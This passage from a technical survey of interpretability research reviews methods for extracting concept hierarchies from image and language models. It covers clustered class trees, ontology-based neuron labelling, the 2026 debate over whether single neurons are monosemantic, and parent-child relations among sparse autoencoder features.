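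*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) clusters the weight vectors that an image classifier's last layer uses to score its classes. It avoids false names by naming each group after the most specific WordNet concept that covers every leaf, which for *bird* and *deer* would be *vertebrate*. Wan and colleagues expect *bird* to be closer to *plane* than to *cat* because birds and planes both appear in the sky. WordNet has no concept for things seen in the sky, or for what fish and boats have in common, so a shared ancestor can miss the reason for a grouping even though it is always true of the whole group. Naming the group after the nearest word vector can capture that reason, but the name may be false of some members.

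*Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) introduced the direct forerunner of the 2026 method, which allowed a looser choice of names. It took candidate names from ConceptNet, a public graph of common-sense knowledge, using part-of, has-a, made-of and property links as well as is-a links. A group of cats and dogs could therefore be named *mammal* or *indoor*. One tree from a small CLIP model divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes first by *vehicle* and then by *meat*.

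### Classification by walking down the tree

A tree of vectors can also classify photographs. Starting at the top, the procedure compares the photograph's vector with the current node's two children, moves to the closer one and repeats this until it reaches a leaf. A person can then check each step of the path it took, such as *animal*, *mammal*, *cat*.

Following the path down the tree can give a different answer from direct classification. In the example with four classes, a photograph of a deer might have a vector that points at 45 degrees. The closest leaf is *deer*, 15 degrees away. But on the way down, the choice is between *horse*, 25 degrees away, and the parent of *bird* and *deer*, 30 degrees away, so the photograph ends up at *horse*.

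Schwalbe and colleagues define faithfulness as the tree's accuracy divided by the accuracy of direct classification, because a tree that captured the model's own similarities should give the same answers. The table shows averages over all models and all three kinds of leaf vector. CUB is a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Dataset | Leaves | Direct accuracy | Tree accuracy | Faithfulness | Maximum depth |
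|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87% | 82% | 94% | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% | 55% | 21 |
| CUB | 200 | 49% | 22% | 37% | 25 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68% | 18% | 26% | 51 |

Depth probably explains much of the decline. A balanced binary tree needs only ten levels for 1,000 leaves, so a depth of 51 means the clustering often added classes one at a time to a long chain. At 97 per cent accuracy per branching decision, the chance of sorting a photograph correctly through 51 decisions would be only about 21 per cent.

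Wan and colleagues, who introduced this kind of classification for trees built from a network's weights, reduce the problem in two ways. They multiply the probabilities along each path and choose the leaf with the highest product, so one uncertain branch near the top does not settle the answer. They also retrain the network to choose the correct branches. On CIFAR-100, the tree's accuracy was 62 per cent without this training and 77 per cent with it, compared with 76 per cent for the original network. The higher figure comes from a network adapted to the tree, so it is weak evidence that the original network contained the same hierarchy.

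Their surveys also had mixed results on how useful the paths are to people. In one, participants saw three images and had to identify the one that the model had misclassified. With the paths, 237 of 600 answers were correct, compared with 87 for heat maps of the important pixels. Random guessing would give about 200. In another survey, which used heavily blurred images, 52 per cent of answers agreed with the tree's prediction although it was correct for only 30 per cent of the images, which suggests that a readable path can make a wrong answer more convincing.

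Schwalbe and colleagues add early stopping, which returns the parent if neither child is similar enough to the photograph. Each node's threshold is set so that only 1 per cent of training examples fall below it. A photograph of a coach, which is not among the leaves, could then be labelled *vehicle* instead of getting a wrong label further down the tree.

One measure of early stopping is the number of steps from the last correct node on the path to the answer. On ImageNet, early stopping reduced the average from 4.3 steps to 2.5, but on CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference. It also did not bring answers closer to the true class in SUMO, a general ontology built by hand. On ImageNet, that distance was 4.0 steps without early stopping and 4.4 with it.

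### Comparison with human ontologies

To judge whether a tree is plausible, Schwalbe and colleagues compare it with SUMO and two other general ontologies, OpenCyc and YAGO. They map each group to the most specific concept in the ontology that covers all its leaves. A link from parent $u$ to child $v$ then scores

$$S(u \to v) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the number of steps down from the parent's concept to the child's. The score is zero if no downward path exists. Links that skip one level still get full marks, and a link that spans four steps gets 0.5. The tree's score is the average over all links.

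This measure is lenient. As defined, it ignores the names the method assigned, so the group named *avifaunal* counts as *vertebrate*. If the ontology places *bird* directly below *vertebrate*, as WordNet does, the link to *bird* gets the maximum score despite the odd grouping. A parent's leaves also always include its child's leaves, so in a tree-shaped ontology a downward path always exists and no link can score zero. As a result, the 13 models' average scores on SUMO range only from 0.86 to 0.89.

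Leaf vectors from photographs gave an average direct accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for those from text. Most of this gap comes from CUB, where photographs reached 75 per cent and text only 4 per cent. On the other three datasets the gap averages about 7 points. The test inputs are also photographs, which favours the vectors averaged from images, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space.

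Text gave more plausible trees than photographs, but only by 0.015 on average. The difference is statistically significant, but photographs sometimes did better. For example, they scored 0.87 for CUB measured against YAGO, while text scored 0.82.

A direct comparison of the trees shows much more disagreement. Schwalbe and colleagues count the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, then divide by the number needed to delete the first and build the second. Between the image tree and the text tree of the same model, this ratio averaged 0.56 to 0.65, depending on the model. For two random trees with 1,000 leaves, it is about 0.54. Trees that differ this much still received similar plausibility scores, which is another reason to doubt that the score separates good trees from bad ones.

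They also report a trade-off between accuracy and plausibility, based on negative correlations across 156 experiments (−0.46 for SUMO). But these experiments combine four very different datasets, and the differences between them could alone produce a negative correlation. CIFAR-10 has high accuracy and SUMO scores around 0.8, while CUB has lower accuracy and SUMO scores around 0.98, perhaps because a general ontology makes few distinctions among bird species. There is no clear trade-off across models, and the larger version of SigLIP has both the highest accuracy and the highest plausibility on SUMO and YAGO.

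The hierarchy in text may come from language alone. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compares language models with versions also trained on images, using the whitened word vectors of Park and colleagues. The pattern of similarities between concepts was almost the same in both, with scores of at least 0.95. These models generate text, so the result applies to CLIP's text encoder only by analogy.

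Keser and colleagues tested agreement with WordNet by adding a class's ancestors to its text description, as in "animal, pet, cat". For the largest CLIP model they tested, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95 to 52 per cent. The model misclassified most images in classes with technical ancestors such as *non-mammalian vertebrate*. The encoder may lack these concepts, or it may handle unusual descriptions badly.

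An untrained network is a better baseline than random trees because it goes through the same extraction steps as the trained one. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues (2023) include this baseline in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*. They study image classifiers that have no text encoder, and build a graph linking neurons whose activations rise and fall together across test images. They then use the graph to compute a vector for each neuron, cluster the vectors and match the clusters to WordNet concepts.

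The F-score combines the share of extracted links that are correct with the share of WordNet links that the method finds. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, training raised the best score from 0.03 to 0.41 when indirect links counted, and from 0.22 to 0.47 for direct links only. Training therefore accounts for most of the agreement, although the untrained network already reached nearly half of the trained score for direct links. On CIFAR-100, the trained scores were lower, at 0.28 with indirect links and 0.40 without them. Networks that also trained on broader categories usually gave better trees.

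### Reshaping the space to fit a chosen hierarchy

If the extracted tree is unsatisfactory, Schwalbe and colleagues can move the vectors towards a preferred one. For two photographs $x$ and $x'$ of classes $C$ and $C'$, they define a target distance:

$$D(x,x') = 2\,d(x,x') + \frac{t(C,C')}{Z} - 2\,d(C,C').$$

Here $d(x,x')$ is the original cosine distance between the photographs, $d(C,C')$ is the distance between the class averages, $t$ is the number of steps between the classes in the preferred tree, and $Z$ puts $t$ on a comparable scale. For two photographs of the same class, only the first term remains, so distances within a class don't change. For photographs of different classes, the first and last terms largely cancel, so the preferred tree determines most of the new distance.

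UMAP, a method that arranges points to match given distances, finds new positions for 2,500 training photographs. A small neural network then learns to map the old positions to the new ones, and this mapping is applied to other photographs. The vision-language model does not change.

Schwalbe and colleagues tried this with four models on CIFAR-10. In the first test, the preferred tree was the original with two leaves swapped, such as *automobile* and *frog*. The transformation left 59 to 85 per cent of the original distance to that tree, depending on the model. Accuracy fell by 9 to 14 points with image averages and by 17 to 21 points with text descriptions. For CLIP with image averages, the error rate more than tripled, from 4 to 14 per cent, though they call the loss in accuracy moderate.

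Moving image vectors towards the tree from the text encoder gave widely varying results. With the model FLAVA, only 13 per cent of the distance remained, and in the example shown, the extracted tree matched the target completely. With SigLIP, the distance grew slightly. Moving the vectors towards the closest valid SUMO tree left 71 to 89 per cent of the distance.

### Limits of clustering

The user supplies the classes that serve as leaves, so the tree can only group those classes. CIFAR-10 has a single *bird* class, so no tree built from it can show whether a model distinguishes owls from canaries. The number of leaves also fixes the number of parents. Ten leaves always produce nine named parents, and 1,000 leaves produce 999, even if the vectors are random.

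Every merge joins exactly two clusters. If *owl*, *canary* and *robin* are equally similar, the method must still pair two of them first, creating a parent that excludes the third. Horta and colleagues ease this problem by removing clusters that match no WordNet concept, which lets a parent have more than two children. Each class can still have only one parent, whereas *piano* has two in WordNet.

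The right-angle pattern that Park and colleagues found for parents and children cannot confirm these trees. If $a$ and $b$ are any two vectors of length 1, their mean is at right angles to the step from the mean to $a$:

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\cdot\frac{a-b}{2} = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2}{4} = 0.$$

*Bird* and *plane* pass this test as easily as *bird* and *owl*.

The results also depend on the settings. Keser and colleagues got their best results with a different distance measure and merging rule from those in the 2026 study. Changing the text for each class from a bare name ("cat") to a phrase ("a photo of a cat") raised the accuracy of one small model's tree from 46 to 67 per cent, but hardly changed its accuracy at direct classification.

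### Linking concepts across layers

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, also use clustering, but they look for concepts within the images of one class and connect them across layers. They divide each image into regions using the network's activations, then cluster the regions separately at each layer. They treat each cluster as a concept, without needing a predefined list of concepts, and people interpret it by looking at its regions.

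To measure a link, Kowal and colleagues first find the earlier concept's direction with a linear probe that separates its regions from random images. For regions that belong to the later concept, they then calculate whether a small step in that direction would bring each region's later activations closer to the later concept's centre. The link's weight is the share of these regions whose activations would move closer.

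The links show which concepts contribute to others. In VGG-16's graph for *tow truck*, wheels and patches of asphalt at one layer contribute to "wheel on the road" at the next. A wheel is not a kind of wheel on the road, so the link is not an is-a relation. A concept can also contribute to several later ones, which a tree does not allow. Is-a distinctions appear occasionally, as in a graph for *jay* where the last layer separated blue jays from other jays, although the training labels did not.

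Removing these concepts from the activations reduced accuracy faster than removing random directions. This is evidence that the networks use the concepts. Comparing class trees with human ontologies cannot provide such evidence. In three networks that Kowal and colleagues analysed at every layer, the number of concepts per class peaked at about 20, roughly a third of the way through the network. By the last layer it had fallen to about two, typically the object and its background. A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute, and one of all layers takes about 36 hours.

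The graphs can help explain individual errors. When the network ResNet50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, the wheels and handlebars matched concepts from the *tricycle* graph, but the background and a folding hood matched concepts from the *rickshaw* graph. But each graph covers only one class, so the method does not produce a general concept, such as *vehicle*, that includes both.

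## Labelling neurons with terms from an existing ontology

Researchers can start from an existing ontology and test which of its terms each neuron detects. The ontology then supplies both the names and the relations between them, whereas with clustering, researchers build a hierarchy first and look for names afterwards. Concept Induction and HINT, two methods for image classifiers, start from an existing ontology. They assume that single neurons have meanings a person can state, which several research groups debated in late 2026.

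### Concept Induction

Concept Induction comes from the Semantic Web, a field in which programs reason over ontologies. It takes positive examples, negative examples and an ontology, and searches for a class that contains all the positives and none of the negatives. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to label neurons, with images that strongly activate a neuron as the positives and images that barely activate it as the negatives.

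They took ResNet50V2, a standard image classifier, and trained it further to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens and streets. It classifies 86 per cent of validation photographs correctly. They chose a layer of 64 neurons near the output, because late layers tend to respond to objects and early ones to lines and textures. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded each neuron's highest activation. A neuron's positive examples are the photographs that bring it to at least 80 per cent of that maximum, and its negative examples are those that bring it to 20 per cent or less. Fourteen neurons never fired, which left 50 to label.

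The reasoning program also has to know what each photograph shows. The photographs come from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have listed the objects in every picture. Dalal and colleagues link each listed object to the class with the same name in a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The network never sees these lists. A program called ECII then searches for the class, or combination of classes, with the highest coverage:

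$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|Z_1| + |Z_2|}{|P \cup N|}.$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative examples, $Z_1$ contains the positives that belong to class $E$, and $Z_2$ contains the negatives that do not. For neuron 1 the best class was *crosswalk*, with a coverage of 0.994.

High coverage is weak evidence that a label is correct when negatives far outnumber positives. If a neuron has 10 positives and 990 negatives, a class that fits none of the photographs is right about all 990 negatives, so its coverage is 0.99. The winning labels for the 50 neurons all scored between 0.96 and 1. One of them, *paper towels* combined with *jar*, scored 0.999, but none of 87 new photographs found with those words activated its neuron.

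Dalal and colleagues therefore test every label on new photographs from a Google Images search for that label. They count a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of these photographs activate the neuron. Of the 186 photographs for *crosswalk*, 165 (89 per cent) activated neuron 1, compared with 29 per cent of the photographs for other labels. Twenty of the 50 neurons passed. In a further set, all of these 20 except one labelled *building* responded significantly more strongly to photographs for their own label than to those for other labels.

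This test is lenient in two ways. It ignores how often a neuron responds to other things, so *central reservation*, the strip between two carriageways, passed with 96 per cent even though 85 per cent of all other photographs also activated the neuron. It also appears to count any activation above zero. The captions give a threshold of 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum, but the published medians fit only a threshold of zero. A label can therefore pass on responses much weaker than those used to choose it.

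### Comparison with other sources of labels

Dalal and colleagues compared their method with two others. CLIP-Dissect, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, uses CLIP to match images with 20,000 common English words and gives each neuron the word that best fits its activations. It needs no lists of objects. The other method prompts GPT-4 with the objects in a neuron's positive and negative photographs to identify what distinguishes the positives. The last column of the table below shows how accurately linear probes on the whole layer detect the proposed concepts, including the unconfirmed ones.

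| Method | Neurons confirmed | Distinct confirmed labels | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 91.6% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 87.6% |

GPT-4 labelled the most neurons successfully, but mostly with names of rooms and scenes, such as *bathroom* and *street scene*, which are close to the classes the network was trained to output. Concept Induction found more varied and specific labels, and Dalal and colleagues rank it first. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect in probe accuracy is less convincing, because it appears only when they keep the 22 best of its 69 concepts and compare them with all 22 from CLIP-Dissect.

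The hierarchy also contributes less than its size suggests. Each photograph is linked to the hierarchy only through its listed objects, so the program can use only the classes of those objects and the more general classes above them. Nearly all the labels the program chose name particular objects, such as *night table* or *teapot*. No neuron received a label like *furniture*, which would have shown that the neuron responds to a general concept.

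### HINT: neurons for general concepts

In *HINT* (2022), Wang, Lee and Qi look for general concepts directly. They score every neuron in a layer for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and for the WordNet concepts above them, such as *canine*, *mammal* and *animal*. They study convolutional networks, in which a layer produces a grid of activation vectors, one for each region of the image.

To score neurons for *mammal*, the method first calculates how strongly the network's output for that concept depends on each region of the grid. It labels regions with a value of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 as *mammal* regions and treats the rest as background. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the *mammal* regions from background and from the regions of other concepts.

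The classifier's weights would be a simple measure of each neuron's importance, but they treat neurons as independent. HINT uses Shapley values instead, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a joint result among the participants:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{M\,|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left|\,\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(L^{S_i \cup d}(r) - L^{S_i}(r)\Big)\right|.$$

Here $d$ is the neuron, $R$ is the set of all regions, and each $S_i$ is a random selection of other neurons. $L^{S}(r)$ is the classifier's confidence that region $r$ shows the concept when the neurons in $S$ keep their activations and random values replace those of all other neurons. The score is the average difference that adding $d$ makes to this confidence.

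For example, a layer might have two neurons, and the classifier's confidence that a region shows a mammal might be 0.9 with both neurons and 0.5 with one or neither. Each neuron then adds 0.4 when the other is present and nothing when it is absent, so each scores the average, 0.2. Testing the neurons one at a time would give both a score of zero.

In the network VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed more than any other to *animal*, *vertebrate*, *mammal* and *carnivore*, and it also contributed to *canine*. Nested concepts share images, so this pattern does not by itself show that the neuron encodes a hierarchy. More than a hundred of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so a neuron that responded only to dogs would also help to pick out carnivores, mammals and animals. Nested word lists caused the same problem in the tests of right angles between parent and child concepts.

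Neurons shared by sibling concepts are more informative, since no photograph of a mammal is also one of a bird. Neurons 199 and 445 contributed to both *mammal* and *bird*, and neurons 322 and 347 to both *reptile* and *bird*. Wang and colleagues attribute this overlap to similarities in body shape. But neuron 199 also contributed to *car*, and the classifier for *bird* responded to car wheels.

### Broad classes from fine labels

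Wang and colleagues found that mammals become steadily easier to detect in later layers of VGG-19, even though the network was trained without a *mammal* label. The F-score of the *mammal* classifier rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.46 in a middle one and about 0.8 in the last one they tested. They conclude that the network forms general concepts without labels for them.

The scores show that the last layers separate mammals from everything else. But a linear classifier could detect mammals by adding up evidence for many specific kinds of mammal, so the network need not have a separate representation of *mammal*. The researchers supplied that label when they trained the classifier.

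Wang and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring neurons could locate objects. They trained a classifier for *animal* on a selection of neurons and used it to draw boxes around birds in the CUB photographs. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered. In VGG-16, the top 10 per cent of neurons placed 67 per cent of boxes correctly, and adding more neurons did not help. In ResNet50, accuracy rose from 60 per cent with the top tenth of neurons to 80 per cent with the top four fifths. So the concept *animal* is concentrated in a few neurons in VGG-16 but spread over most of the layer in ResNet50, where the label of any single neuron reveals little about the concept.

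### Concepts that the ontology lacks

HINT cannot find a concept that is missing from its hierarchy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot find distinctions within the 1,000 classes, for example between adult huskies and puppies. If a neuron responds to the rounded shapes of birds' bodies and car wheels, HINT reports *bird* and *car* as if the neuron had two separate meanings, because WordNet has no term for what the neuron detects.

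Dalal and colleagues argue that 20,000 common words are too few for fields such as genetics or medical diagnosis, and that a specialist ontology would supply the missing terms. But someone would also have to annotate the images with those terms, or with more specific ones below them in the ontology. Combining terms helps a little, because a combination doesn't need its own entry in the ontology. For example, neuron 16 received the label *mountain* and *bushes*.

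A more radical approach is to drop the fixed vocabulary and have a language model describe each neuron freely. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does this with AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. A free description can express almost anything, but it has no assigned place in a hierarchy. Someone must still work out whether "birds of prey at night" falls under "birds", a step that using terms from an existing ontology avoids.

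### The case against single neurons

Even a perfect vocabulary cannot label neurons that have no clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) makes the best-known argument that many neurons lack one. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a single neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have usually attributed this to superposition. Much of the field therefore adopted SAE features, rather than neurons, as its units of analysis.

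Bricken and colleagues also show why a network might mix concepts without superposition. Imagine four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different word, and a model with one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts correctly after A but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8.$$

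If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to choose between two words, so the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to both.

In this example, the loss is the same whichever two inputs share the neuron. If the inputs are *owl*, *canary*, *oak* and *pine*, a neuron shared by *owl* and *canary* detects birds, but one shared by *owl* and *oak* has no sensible name. The dispute of 2026 is largely about whether real networks are more likely to learn the first kind of neuron.

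### The challenge of 2026

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that individual neurons do correspond to single concepts. Cammarata's early studies of InceptionV1 had helped to establish the older view that many do not. Cammarata now attributes the confusing neurons in that network's late layers to flaws in its design and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Smaller versions of the network did not combine unrelated things in one neuron. They had a single neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions replaced with neurons for specific cars.

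Cammarata examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately because they can have different meanings. Roughly 90 per cent of these had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how much weight weak activations receive. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts such extensions as part of one job, but a stricter judge might count them as several.

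Tigges and colleagues followed in November with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Given only a neuron's description, a second language model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

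inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the result for weak activations came from one model and left out a subnetwork that processes every token. With it included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. In tests on 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model needs to keep its loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 38 to 22 per cent as the models grew, but the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is far more than anyone could read as a list of concepts for one word. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 per cent figure.

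A single behaviour can involve far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The paper also reports that neurons give explanations as sparse as those from SAEs.

### What a neuron contributes

Most of the older evidence for polysemanticity came from the inputs that activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at the neuron's output. In a language model, each neuron adds one fixed vector to the model's running representation of the text, scaled by how active the neuron is. They interpreted these vectors and tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled,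 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. The questions have little else in common, and an automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention John. Concept Induction would also miss this effect on the output, since it labels a neuron only by what activates it.

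Facts were spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented related concepts. A follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

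Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running representation, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Many extraction methods read the running representation, so they would still have to separate overlapping directions. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still took the older view, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context.

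The 2026 studies make it much more plausible that a short label can describe what most neurons do when strongly active. The evidence comes from several models, and includes experiments that changed the neurons as well as reading examples. The exact share of single-purpose neurons is less certain because it depends on what counts as one purpose.

### Relations between labelled neurons

Labelling each neuron accurately is not enough to build an ontology, because an accurate label can be at the wrong level of generality. Suppose a neuron fires only on passages about birds, and an agent describes it as detecting animals. Few random passages are about animals, so the description would still separate the neuron's passages from random text almost perfectly. Placing the neuron in a hierarchy requires a harder test that includes passages about fish and mammals as negatives.

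When two neurons are labelled *owl* and *bird*, the is-a relation between them comes from WordNet and may not hold in the network. The *bird* neuron might not activate on owls, as in feature absorption. None of the figures above measures how often a general neuron is active when a more specific one is. A network can also group things by something other than kind, as the "John" neuron does with a password cracker and an evangelist that share only a name.

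Cammarata's image classifiers suggest that a large network may have no single neuron for *car*, because a neuron for cars may split into neurons for specific cars as a network grows. The parent concept would then correspond to a group of neurons. Even a layer of 64 neurons has $2^{64}$ possible groups, far too many to test. Dalal, in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge* (2024), proposes testing only groups of neurons whose labels are already related in meaning, such as the two that respond to buildings. This makes the search manageable, but it can find only groups that the ontology already suggests.

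## Finding parent and child features in a flat sparse autoencoder

Researchers can infer relations between units from which units are active together, instead of taking them from a human-built ontology. The units are usually the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A standard SAE is flat, meaning that nothing in its training links one feature to another, so researchers have to work out the hierarchy after training.

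### Feature splitting

Signs of hierarchy in SAEs first appeared when researchers trained SAEs of different sizes on the same activations. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on activations from a small language model. The smallest had a single feature for base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters and digits. The middle one had three such features, and the largest had many more. When a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, it is called feature splitting.

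Two of the three base64 features were easy to explain, since one responded mostly to letters and the other to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found readable text. They had not been looking for a distinction between encoded text and other base64 strings.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model packs many similar, specific features close together, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one general feature. If so, the features in small dictionaries would be parents of the features in larger ones. But the links they found between dictionary sizes did not form a tree, because features merged as well as split from one size to the next.

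Matching features across SAEs of different sizes can also produce false parents, because every feature has a closest match whether or not that match is its parent. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each feature of a larger SAE with the feature of a smaller one whose direction was most similar. Some pairs were nearly identical and others showed feature splitting, but in some the two features had little in common, perhaps because the smaller SAE had no feature for the concept.

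Some splits are more useful than others. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a harmless split, in which an SAE has one feature for text beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes over-splitting, in which a simple yes-or-no property splits into many smaller features that are harder to interpret.

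### Activation coverage and masked cosine similarity

Within a single dictionary, the usual test for a parent is activation coverage, the share of a child's active inputs on which the parent is also active. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, write the condition as

$$\frac{\sum_x \mathbf{1}\big(f_p(x) > 0 \ \text{and}\ f_c(x) > 0\big)}{\sum_x \mathbf{1}\big(f_c(x) > 0\big)} > \tau,$$

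where $f_p(x)$ and $f_c(x)$ are the activation strengths of the parent and the child on input $x$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

Suppose the *owl* feature is active on 200 images, the *bird* feature on 1,000, and both on 190. *Bird* is then active on 95 per cent of the *owl* images, while *owl* is active on only 19 per cent of the *bird* images. With a coverage threshold of 90 per cent, *bird* becomes the parent of *owl*. If coverage were high in both directions, the two features would probably be duplicates.

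Bricken and colleagues used a related measure, masked cosine similarity, to link features across dictionaries of different sizes. They take the inputs on which one feature is active and compute the cosine between the two features' activation strengths over those inputs. They then repeat this for the inputs on which the other feature is active, and keep the larger result:

$$\text{MCS}(p,c) = \max_{S \in \{S_p,\, S_c\}} \frac{\sum_{x\in S} f_p(x)\,f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x\in S} f_p(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{x\in S} f_c(x)^2}}.$$

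Here $S_p$ and $S_c$ are the sets of inputs on which $p$ and $c$ are active.

If every activation were either 0 or 1, this score would be the square root of the larger of the two coverages. For *owl* and *bird* it would be $\sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.97$. Bricken and colleagues draw a link when the score exceeds about 0.4, which in this simplified case requires only 16 per cent coverage. They chose that threshold to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing the variety of splits, so their links are much looser than an is-a relation.

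The score is also the same in both directions, because it keeps the larger value. Between dictionaries of different sizes, the parent can be the feature from the smaller one. Within one dictionary, researchers need another rule, such as treating the feature that is active more often as the parent. When Grandien and colleagues built graphs with masked cosine similarity instead of coverage, the parents were less consistently active on their children's inputs.

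### Feature families

O'Neill and colleagues were among the first to extract whole hierarchies from one flat SAE. They used an OpenAI model to turn the summaries of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers into one vector each, then trained separate SAEs on the two fields, with 3,072 to 9,216 features. They had one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description where it would be active, and kept only the features for which these predictions were accurate.

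The next step is to count how often each pair of features is active on the same paper. Dividing this count by how often the first feature is active gives

$$C_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i},$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of papers that activate both features and $N_i$ the number that activate feature $i$. This is the activation coverage of $i$ by $j$. The method discards values below 0.1 and builds a maximum spanning tree from the rest, which connects the features through the strongest links without forming a loop. Each link then points from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. A family consists of a feature that has no parent and everything below it. Finally, the method removes the parents, rebuilds the tree to look for narrower families, and merges families that overlap heavily. It does this for three rounds.

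A spanning tree can drop true links. If *owl* implies *bird* and both imply *animal*, all three links have a strength of 1 when measured from the narrower feature. The tree can keep only two of them, and if it keeps the two to *animal*, *owl* and *bird* become siblings. A later round can recover the missing link once *animal* is removed. The low threshold causes false links, since a feature can become a parent even if it is inactive on most of its child's inputs.

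The families typically had five to seven members, and between 23 and 41 per cent of features belonged to a family that a language model could describe accurately. In a good hierarchy, children should appear with their parent much more often than with each other. They did so 7 to 12 times as often in astronomy, but only 1.2 to 3.5 times as often in machine learning. At 1.2, siblings appear together almost as often as parents and children do, which suggests a group of related topics rather than alternatives under one heading.

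O'Neill and colleagues also used the families to steer a search engine for papers, by raising or lowering features in a query's vector. Lowering a whole family worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, but raising a whole family did not. They suggest that suppressing a topic requires suppressing its narrow features too, while promoting a general topic does not require activating all of them.

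### A graph that allows several parents

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao et al., 2026) builds a graph instead of a tree. It trains an SAE with 8,192 features on vectors of small image patches from CLIP, the vision-language model used for the clustered trees. The training encourages the first features to be general, so this SAE is not strictly flat. However, the graph method uses only activations, so it works on any SAE.

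For a possible parent $u$ and child $v$, the method computes

$$C_{uv} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ u,\,v\ \text{active}} a_v(x)}{\sum_{x:\ v\ \text{active}} a_v(x)},$$

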